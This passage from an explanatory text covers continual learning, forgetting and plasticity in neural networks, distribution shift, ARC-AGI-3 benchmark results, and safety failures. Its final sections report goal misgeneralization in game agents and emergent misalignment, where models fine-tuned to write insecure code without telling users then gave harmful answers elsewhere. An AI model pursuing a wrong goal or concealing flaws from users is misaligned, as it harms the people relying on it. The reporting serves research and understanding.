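L_B is the loss on task B, θ*_A,i is the value of weight i at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sharply the loss on task A rises when weight i changes. In effect, a spring pulls each weight toward its old value, and the springs are stiffest for the weights where a change would raise the loss on task A most.

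The penalty comes from Bayes' theorem. The probability distribution over weights, given task A's data, contains everything that data implies about the weights, so it can replace the data when task B begins. This distribution is too complicated to calculate for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value and narrower where F_i is larger.

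In the fruit model, the single-apple baskets give the apple's weight an F of 1 and the pear's weight an F of 0, because the pear's price had no effect on the estimates. The table shows the result of training on the second basket with λ = 1.

| Training on the second basket | w₁ | w₂ | One apple ($1) | One of each ($3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 2.00 | 1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
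| Equal penalty on both weights | 1.67 | 0.67 | $1.67 | $2.33 |
| EWC | 1.00 | 2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Each task rearranged the pixels of every image in a new, fixed way. With ordinary training, the network soon lost its accuracy on the first arrangement. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved that accuracy fairly well but kept the network from learning the second arrangement properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of arrangements, and its error rate grew only modestly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). The total score stayed below 1 with ordinary training, while agents with EWC learned several games. Those agents also replayed recent experience and had a few separate weights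 for each game, so the penalty was not solely responsible for their performance. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit tests and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows new learning.

### Where the penalty fails

EWC treats each weight separately, so it can penalise changes that the old task allows. Suppose the fruit model learns the mixed basket first and settles on $1.50 for each fruit. The old task needs only the sum of the two weights to stay at $3, but EWC penalises any change to either one. When single apples arrive, training ends with an apple at $1.25 and a mixed basket at $2.75, so both estimates are wrong. Training with replay would still reach the right prices. The F values can also be inaccurate. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that the most common way of calculating them is a particularly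 crude approximation.

Van de Ven and Tolias showed that the success of a continual-learning method depends heavily on what the network has to do. They split the ten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) and trained on one pair at a time. When the network was given the pair a digit came from, EWC scored 98.6%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary training. When it had to classify a digit as even or odd without being given the pair, EWC scored only 64.0%, compared with 59.2% for ordinary training and 98.4% for training on all the digits together. Only methods with replay scored above 90%. When the network had to identify the digit itself, EWC failed completely. A network that never trains on 0s and 2s together has little from which to learn the difference, and keeping its old weights does not provide that information.

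These tests may exaggerate the advantage of replay, because the training data never returned to an old digit. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) argues that old classes recur naturally in many applications, and that stored examples then help much less.

Changing data raises two further problems for EWC. It calculates its penalties when one task ends and another begins, so a person or a drift detector has to identify that moment, and gradual drift may not have one. EWC also protects old knowledge even when it is no longer true. If the price of an apple really rises from $1 to $2, the penalty in the fruit model holds the estimate at $1.50.

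### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare and colleagues studied whether a network can keep learning new tasks, regardless of whether it remembers old ones. They turned ImageNet into a long sequence of small tasks, each with two classes chosen at random, such as cats and houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes and then classified 200 new ones. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except those of its output layer, which the researchers reset. Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy had to come from the network.

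Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear classifier or worse. The team's preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%, roughly doubling the error rate. The decline appeared with many designs and training settings, though the settings affected when it began.

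A second experiment separated this loss from forgetting. An 18-layer network learned to recognize 100 classes of small photographs, adding five at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. Its earlier training helped at first, making it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After about 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

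The researchers looked for causes in networks trained on a sequence of 800 digit tasks with rearranged pixels. They found three changes:

- Up to a quarter of the hidden units had died, meaning that they output zero for every image the researchers tried. In this kind of network, such a unit receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing.
- The average size of the weights kept growing, which tends to make gradient descent slower.
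- The units had become more alike. A hundred units that all respond in nearly the same way give the next layer little more information than one.

These signs don't explain everything. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, although the three measures looked much the same as in ordinary training.

To counter the decline, Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation. It trains the network as usual but also keeps a running score of each hidden unit's usefulness:

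new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights).

Occasionally, the program replaces the unit with the lowest score. It gives the replacement random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the network's predictions do not change. A new unit would have the lowest score, so the program protects it from replacement for a set number of updates while it learns. In the experiment with 100 classes, replacing a unit about once every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units was enough to remove the loss of plasticity. The method also gave the best results on the ImageNet pairs.

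Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires a source of randomness as well as gradient descent. Their results are less clear-cut, because a standard penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On the digit tasks, the same penalty only reduced the loss of plasticity. Nobody knows how far the results apply to large language models, which the researchers considered impossible to study systematically because a single training run costs millions of dollars. They also note that networks may not lose plasticity when there are few tasks.

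### The difference from STAGGER

STAGGER also relearned more slowly after long training, but only because new examples had to outweigh the old evidence in its counts. Gradient descent keeps no tally of earlier examples, and learning to tell stop signs from school buses does not contradict anything a network has learned about cats and houses. The network learns more slowly because parts of it have stopped working.

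The two problems also require different treatments. STAGGER needed only more examples to recover, but more examples do not revive a dead unit. In the digit experiment, units that died in the first layer stayed dead.

EWC resembles STAGGER more closely, because each task it protects makes the model harder to change. If apples had cost $1 in one earlier task and the price then rose to $2, the fruit model would raise its estimate to $1.50. After four such tasks, it would raise its estimate only to $1.20.

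### What fine-tuning forgets

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on a narrower task, either with supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce example answers, or with reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much each method makes a model forget. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a larger one on a simulated robot task. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared models from the two methods that did equally well on the new task.

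Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones, most of all when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in other skills.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

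Σ over answers of p_old · ln(p_old / p_new).

Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong one. The original model gives them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. Reinforcement learning rewards either right answer, so it might end at 85%, 14% and 1%, a divergence of 0.78. If the supervised fine-tuning examples all happen to answer B, the model might end at 1%, 98% and 1%. It would be right just as often, but the divergence would be 3.25.

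In a small test with digits, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. In the language models it explained 71%. The digit test was simple enough for the researchers to work out which example answers would change the network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training on answers the model already tends to give.

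These experiments taught skills, whereas O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that "zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model then had to answer new questions, such as whether a zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

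The model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly when its training data only repeated each fact in two formats, and 46% when the data had 24 varied examples per fact, including questions and consequences. Two methods that trained the model on its own answers, guided by a copy given the fact, reached 27% and 31%. Both did better than a similar method that used the copy's answers (13%), which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, but worse than direct training on the varied examples.

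In another experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied the two kinds of data separately. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model could still answer.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The outcome depended on how the model learned the later facts. Forgotten material also left traces, as in some of the early networks. A model trained on repeated statements typically kept 69% of the increase in likelihood that training had given to the statement of a fact, even when it failed every question about that fact.

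Both studies used small models and narrow training sets. Continued pretraining trains a model on large amounts of new text and changes its weights on a different scale, so the model may forget differently.

### Keeping new information outside the weights

A developer can avoid these problems by leaving the weights unchanged and putting new information in the prompt. When O'Neill and colleagues gave the original model the relevant fact along with each question, it answered 91% of the questions correctly. However, they marked these answers more leniently than those that scored 46%, and a real system would have to find the relevant fact itself.

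In most current agents, the underlying model stays fixed while notes and documents accumulate outside it, according to *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026). If every note goes into every prompt, the prompt grows with each example. The method in *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) keeps the prompt's length constant by retrieving a limited number of notes for each question. But the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes how outdated documents and low-quality entries come to dominate what a system retrieves, and concludes that external memory needs a way to forget. Deciding which old examples to trust was also a problem for FLORA.

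*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating one model with 8 billion weights. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, rewrite the instructions or notes in the prompt. The others include supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and self-distillation, which fine-tunes the model while holding it close to its own earlier predictions.

The results depended on what had changed. When the model learned three unrelated skills in turn, GEPA raised its financial reasoning score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the next task. Only self-distillation finished with no skill below its starting level.

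The ranking changed when the task was to learn facts that had been revised on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA did best on the revised facts but scored only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation did poorly on the revised facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the revisions without a corresponding loss on unchanged facts. A separate test with chains of actions in an email program favoured neither notes nor fine-tuning, since both helped.

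None of the eight methods looked up individual facts in an external store. GEPA and ACE put everything into one prompt, so their losses on unchanged facts are weak evidence against a memory that retrieves only the facts relevant to a question.

### Learning from a weak signal

The same study includes a test with noisy incoming data. The model processed companies' annual reports one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The labels were correct, but an annual report is a very weak predictor of the next month's price. This is noise in Schlimmer and Granger's broad sense, like a day when the usual signs of rain fail. The market also changed over the period, so the data contained drift as well as noise.

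GRPO, which had handled the revised facts well, became less accurate on both past and future years. It compares several of the model's answers to the same question and reinforces the correct ones, so when outcomes are close to random, it often reinforces bad reasoning. If the best possible prediction were right 52% of the time and its failures behaved like random label noise at a rate of 48%, Angluin and Laird's factor would require 625 times as many examples as clean data. GEPA added general advice about financial analysis to its prompt and also did worse on future years.

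Self-distillation did best on future years. Its accuracy on them rose from around 50% to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. Part of the rise may reflect which future years were left to test, since fewer remained as training went on. Still, chance outcomes misled self-distillation less than the other methods, and it had also been the slowest to accept revised facts.

The other experiments on forgetting and plasticity changed the task without adding errors to the labels. Even the share-price test had no false reports or wrong labels, so it does not show how a language model that keeps learning would perform when some of the new information is false.

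## Language models and agents in new situations, 2016 to 2026

Most language models keep the same weights after release. When the world changes or a user brings an unfamiliar kind of problem, the model can draw only on its training and the prompt. Researchers disagree about how well models handle such cases, partly because it is often unclear which problems are unfamiliar to a model.

### What counts as new

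The researchers who tested wildlife-camera and X-ray models had the training data, so they could make sure it contained nothing from the test camera or hospital. The training data of leading language models is vast, and outsiders cannot inspect it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that this makes distribution shift very hard to study in such models, because outsiders cannot measure how far a test question is from the training data.

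A model's own output sometimes suggests that its training data included material related to a test. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that began in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of a pair into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, describes a check of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave the grids as numbers and did not mention the test or any colours, but the model's written reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC puzzles do. Its training data therefore very probably included ARC material, though not necessarily the secret test puzzles.

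Keeping the test puzzles secret does not fully solve the problem. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Most of the test puzzles then closely resemble one in the training data, even though none has leaked. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of its test, whether or not anybody intended it.

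A question can also be new without being out of distribution. Each draw from the urn of emails is a new slip from the same distribution. A mathematics exam written last week cannot be in the training data of a model released last year, so the model cannot get a high score by copying the answers. But if the exam resembles earlier ones, a high score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a different kind of problem.

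### Facts that change after training

Dates are the clearest evidence that something is new to a model, because it cannot have learned about events after its training data ended. The information may be missing, or the correct answer may have changed, as when a country elects a new prime minister. The second case is concept shift, so the wording of the question does not show that the model's answer is out of date.

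Errors of this kind accumulate, but not necessarily at a steady rate. Suppose 10% of the facts people ask about have a 50% chance each of changing in any year, and the other 90% have a 1% chance each. If a changed fact never changes back, the share of outdated answers is 5.9% after one year, 9.3% after two and 11.4% after three. The share grows fastest at first because the least stable facts go out of date soonest. If people ask mostly about recent events, the share of wrong answers will be higher from the start.

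The tests with Wikipedia showed that retraining on revised facts only partly solves this. A system that looks facts up instead has to search even when the question is familiar.

### Familiar problems with small changes

Another way to get new questions is to alter old ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this with familiar mathematics problems, by changing the numbers or adding irrelevant clauses. For example, a shop might sell 12 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, or 36 in all. If the first number becomes 17, the answer becomes 51, and a model that had memorised "36" would be wrong. If the problem instead adds that 3 of the apples came from a different farm, the answer is still 36.

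Zhao and colleagues cite it among work showing that changes irrelevant to the answer, such as a distracting phrase, could substantially lower the scores of leading models. The models often used the irrelevant detail in their reasoning. One plausible reason is that school problems rarely contain a number that the solution does not need, so using every number works as a shortcut but fails when a problem includes an unnecessary one.

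These results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and it would be a mistake to assume that the best models of 2026 fail in the same way. But a smaller drop on altered problems would not prove that memorisation had stopped. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the original questions and solves a share s of all other questions by reasoning. It scores m + (1 − m)s on the originals and s on the altered versions, so the gap is

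m(1 − s).

The same amount of memorisation, with m at 20%, produces a gap of 8 percentage points if the model can solve 60% of new questions, but only 0.4 points if it can solve 98%. A large gap is evidence of memorisation, but a small one may only mean the problems have become easy for the model.

### Reasoning in an artificial language

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by generating all the data themselves. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each problem has a short string of letters and two operations to apply in turn. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final string.

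When the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data, the models got every problem completely right. The table shows the results for other combinations.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
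| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the answers are right but the intermediate steps are wrong. The answers are right because APPLE becomes CCYRN whichever of the two operations comes first. The models wrote the intermediate string for the order used in training. Written reasoning can therefore fail to match the problem even when the answer is correct.

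In the first two rows, the models completed the first operation and then went wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models were imitating the most similar combination from training. The training data also allowed this mistake. In the first row, an initial "move" was always followed by "replace", so a model could fit those examples without using the name of the second operation. This may be why the failure was easy to repair. The models generally learned the missing combination quickly once it was added to the training data at a rate of about 15 examples in every 100,000.

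The researchers also changed the length and format of the problems. Models trained only on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and often added or dropped letters to produce the length they had trained on. Models trained on problems with one number of steps did badly on problems with a different number. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the question also lowered scores, and insertions lowered them the most. Changes to the letters or the operations mattered more than changes to the rest of the wording.

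The near-zero scores overstate these failures, because a single wrong letter counts as a total failure. For new combinations of familiar operations, the average edit distance was 0.13. Edit distance measures how much of the output needs correcting, and 0 is a perfect match.

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, they state that with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

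test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + √(ln(1/δ)/2n),

where n is the number of training examples and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. This provides little support. A new combination never occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the bound allows any error rate. An upper limit that rises with Δ also does not mean that the error itself must rise. The last term is a further problem, because it is valid for a model chosen before anyone draws the training sample, not for one fitted to that sample. For the networks that fitted 50,000 random labels, it would promise an error below 1% on fresh random labels, where the true error is about 90%.

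Zhao and colleagues trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights from scratch, and the results were similar at every size. They also found the same trends when they fine-tuned two public language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights. These results partly answer the objection that the models in the experiments were small and had learned nothing except these puzzles.

But the two public models had answered the puzzles at random before fine-tuning, so they learned these operations from the same narrow data. The experiments are good evidence that narrow training produces narrow reasoning, even in fairly large models, but weaker evidence about a model trained on many thousands of kinds of problem. The steps needed for a new question may already have appeared in that model's training data in many other combinations.

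### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests much larger models on tasks meant to be unlike anything in their training data. It replaces the old puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal, and has to discover both by pressing a few keys or clicking on cells. Members of the public tried every game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had finished on their first attempt.

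The designers also tried to prevent the kind of training that had weakened the earlier tests. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the model takes a, the model earns

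(h/a)²

for that level, up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as a person therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first one as quickly as a person earns 1/15 of the total, or about 6.7%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get that score by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in about one game in 13. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists the next records as 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on July 24, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

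All these scores come from simple setups that are the same for every company's models. ARC Prize used one of them, the Standard harness, for the 62.7% result. This harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second setup, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. The choice of setup mattered more than how long the model reasoned. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the Provider Adapter.

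The same thing had happened with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% because it kept the reasoning that the official setup had discarded after every action. Some of the low early scores therefore came from losing this reasoning rather than from an inability to handle new games.

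Newer models have gone further. ARC Prize's *Results* includes these scores from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 2.55% |
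| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 0.42% |

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, results can come from either setup, so the newest scores are not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%. Even so, Inkling 2 Small is within two points of the best models on the 2019 test and almost a hundred points behind on the 2026 one. A model's score on an old, widely copied test can evidently be a very poor predictor of its score on a newer one.

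### What the rise in scores shows

The best models can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from a modest number of attempts. The games were private, so the models could not have copied known solutions. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and machines, and had argued in a paper in the spring that highly efficient adaptation was still well out of reach.

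It is less clear how unfamiliar the games were to Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games. There is no proof that it did, and ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning.

Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzles, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the same type, although his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. His results predate Astra and the November models.

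ARC Prize describes the games' rules as deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This also makes the games simpler than most real situations, because a player whose prediction fails can conclude at once that its idea of the rules is wrong. A weather forecaster cannot conclude this from one failed forecast, because even a sound rule sometimes fails. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests how quickly a model can learn a new rule, but not whether it can tell noise from change. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence.

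### The right skill and the wrong goal

A model that cannot solve a puzzle usually does little harm, but an agent that acts in the world can do damage when its surroundings change. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included distributional change among its research problems for this reason. Its examples include a robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals and then uses them in an office, and speech recognisers trained on clear recordings that failed on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers. A safety check that relies on a trained model can fail in the same way.

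Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

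In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Moving right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and was apparently easier to learn. This is the same problem as a shortcut in a classifier, except that here the shortcut determines what the agent pursues. The reward was correct, so checking it would not have revealed the fault.

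Counting coins would hide much of this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, found that its agent still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because a player that runs to the right often touches a coin on the way. The study suggests that the difference may arise because its agent was better at avoiding enemies and obstacles.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence by asking whether the agent's behaviour is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or if it is following a policy with no goal. As a simplified case, suppose an agent moves right 18 times in 20 moves. An agent that moves right 95% of the time would produce this particular sequence about 1,000 times as often as one that chooses left or right at random. If the agent also earns little reward, it has probably learned the wrong goal.

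Similar failures occurred in other games. In one maze, the reward during training was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. In another, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices were consistent with the training data, because the colour and the shape had always appeared together.

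In a third game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level could learn to find them anywhere in it. The maze required more variation, as the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

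### Narrow training with broad effects

In CoinRun, the fault was already present when training ended, and a change in the game exposed it. Fine-tuning can also create a fault in situations that the new training data do not cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training data gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class about security, so the code alone does not explain it.

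In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the form of emergent misalignment. The effect is broad but uneven, with a fine-tuned model answering some unrelated questions much worse than others. They first tried to avoid it by changing the learning schedule in one of these fine-tuning tasks, but found no convincing case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Such a schedule may still exist, but the result suggests that small adjustments to training are not an easy solution.

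They then examined the models' internal activity. A model's activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards, so some of the unevenness comes from the original model. Fine-tuning also changed the internal activity in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, with moderate to high overlap. This fits the idea that training on one task shifts something the model uses for many tasks, much as learning the price of a mixed basket of fruit changed the model's estimate for a single apple.

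A developer who fine-tunes a model for programming will naturally test its programming, and the model may pass all those tests while its medical or financial advice gets worse. In ordinary distribution shift, the world comes to differ from the training data, but here an update to the model makes old test results unreliable, even though the users and their questions can stay the same.

### What a successful test covers

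Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If the tasks it gets after deployment come from the same distribution, its true rate of serious failure is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if 1% of those tasks are of a kind the tests left out, the rate could be as high as about 1.3%, because the agent might fail all of them. Running more of the same tests would not reduce that extra percentage point.

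*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an agent's actions can change the situations it encounters even if the rules of its environment stay the same. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a situation unlike any in the tests, an agent has about a 39% chance of reaching at least one such situation during a 50-action task. A test that only examines single actions from familiar situations would miss most of this risk. An agent can also gain new tools, permissions and users when it is released, which change the effects its mistakes can have.

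A system will not necessarily fail when the conditions of use differ from those of testing. According to the same paper, the outcome depends on which features have changed, whether safe behaviour depends on them, and how robust the system is. Moving the coin ruined the CoinRun agent's results, but changing the background colour might have had no effect. A single measure of the distance between two distributions cannot distinguish these cases.

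Developers can make tests more informative by varying the features likely to change in use, especially those that have always appeared together in training. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels corrected most of the fault, but someone first had to think of moving it. Thousands more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would not have distinguished an agent that seeks coins from one that only runs to the right.
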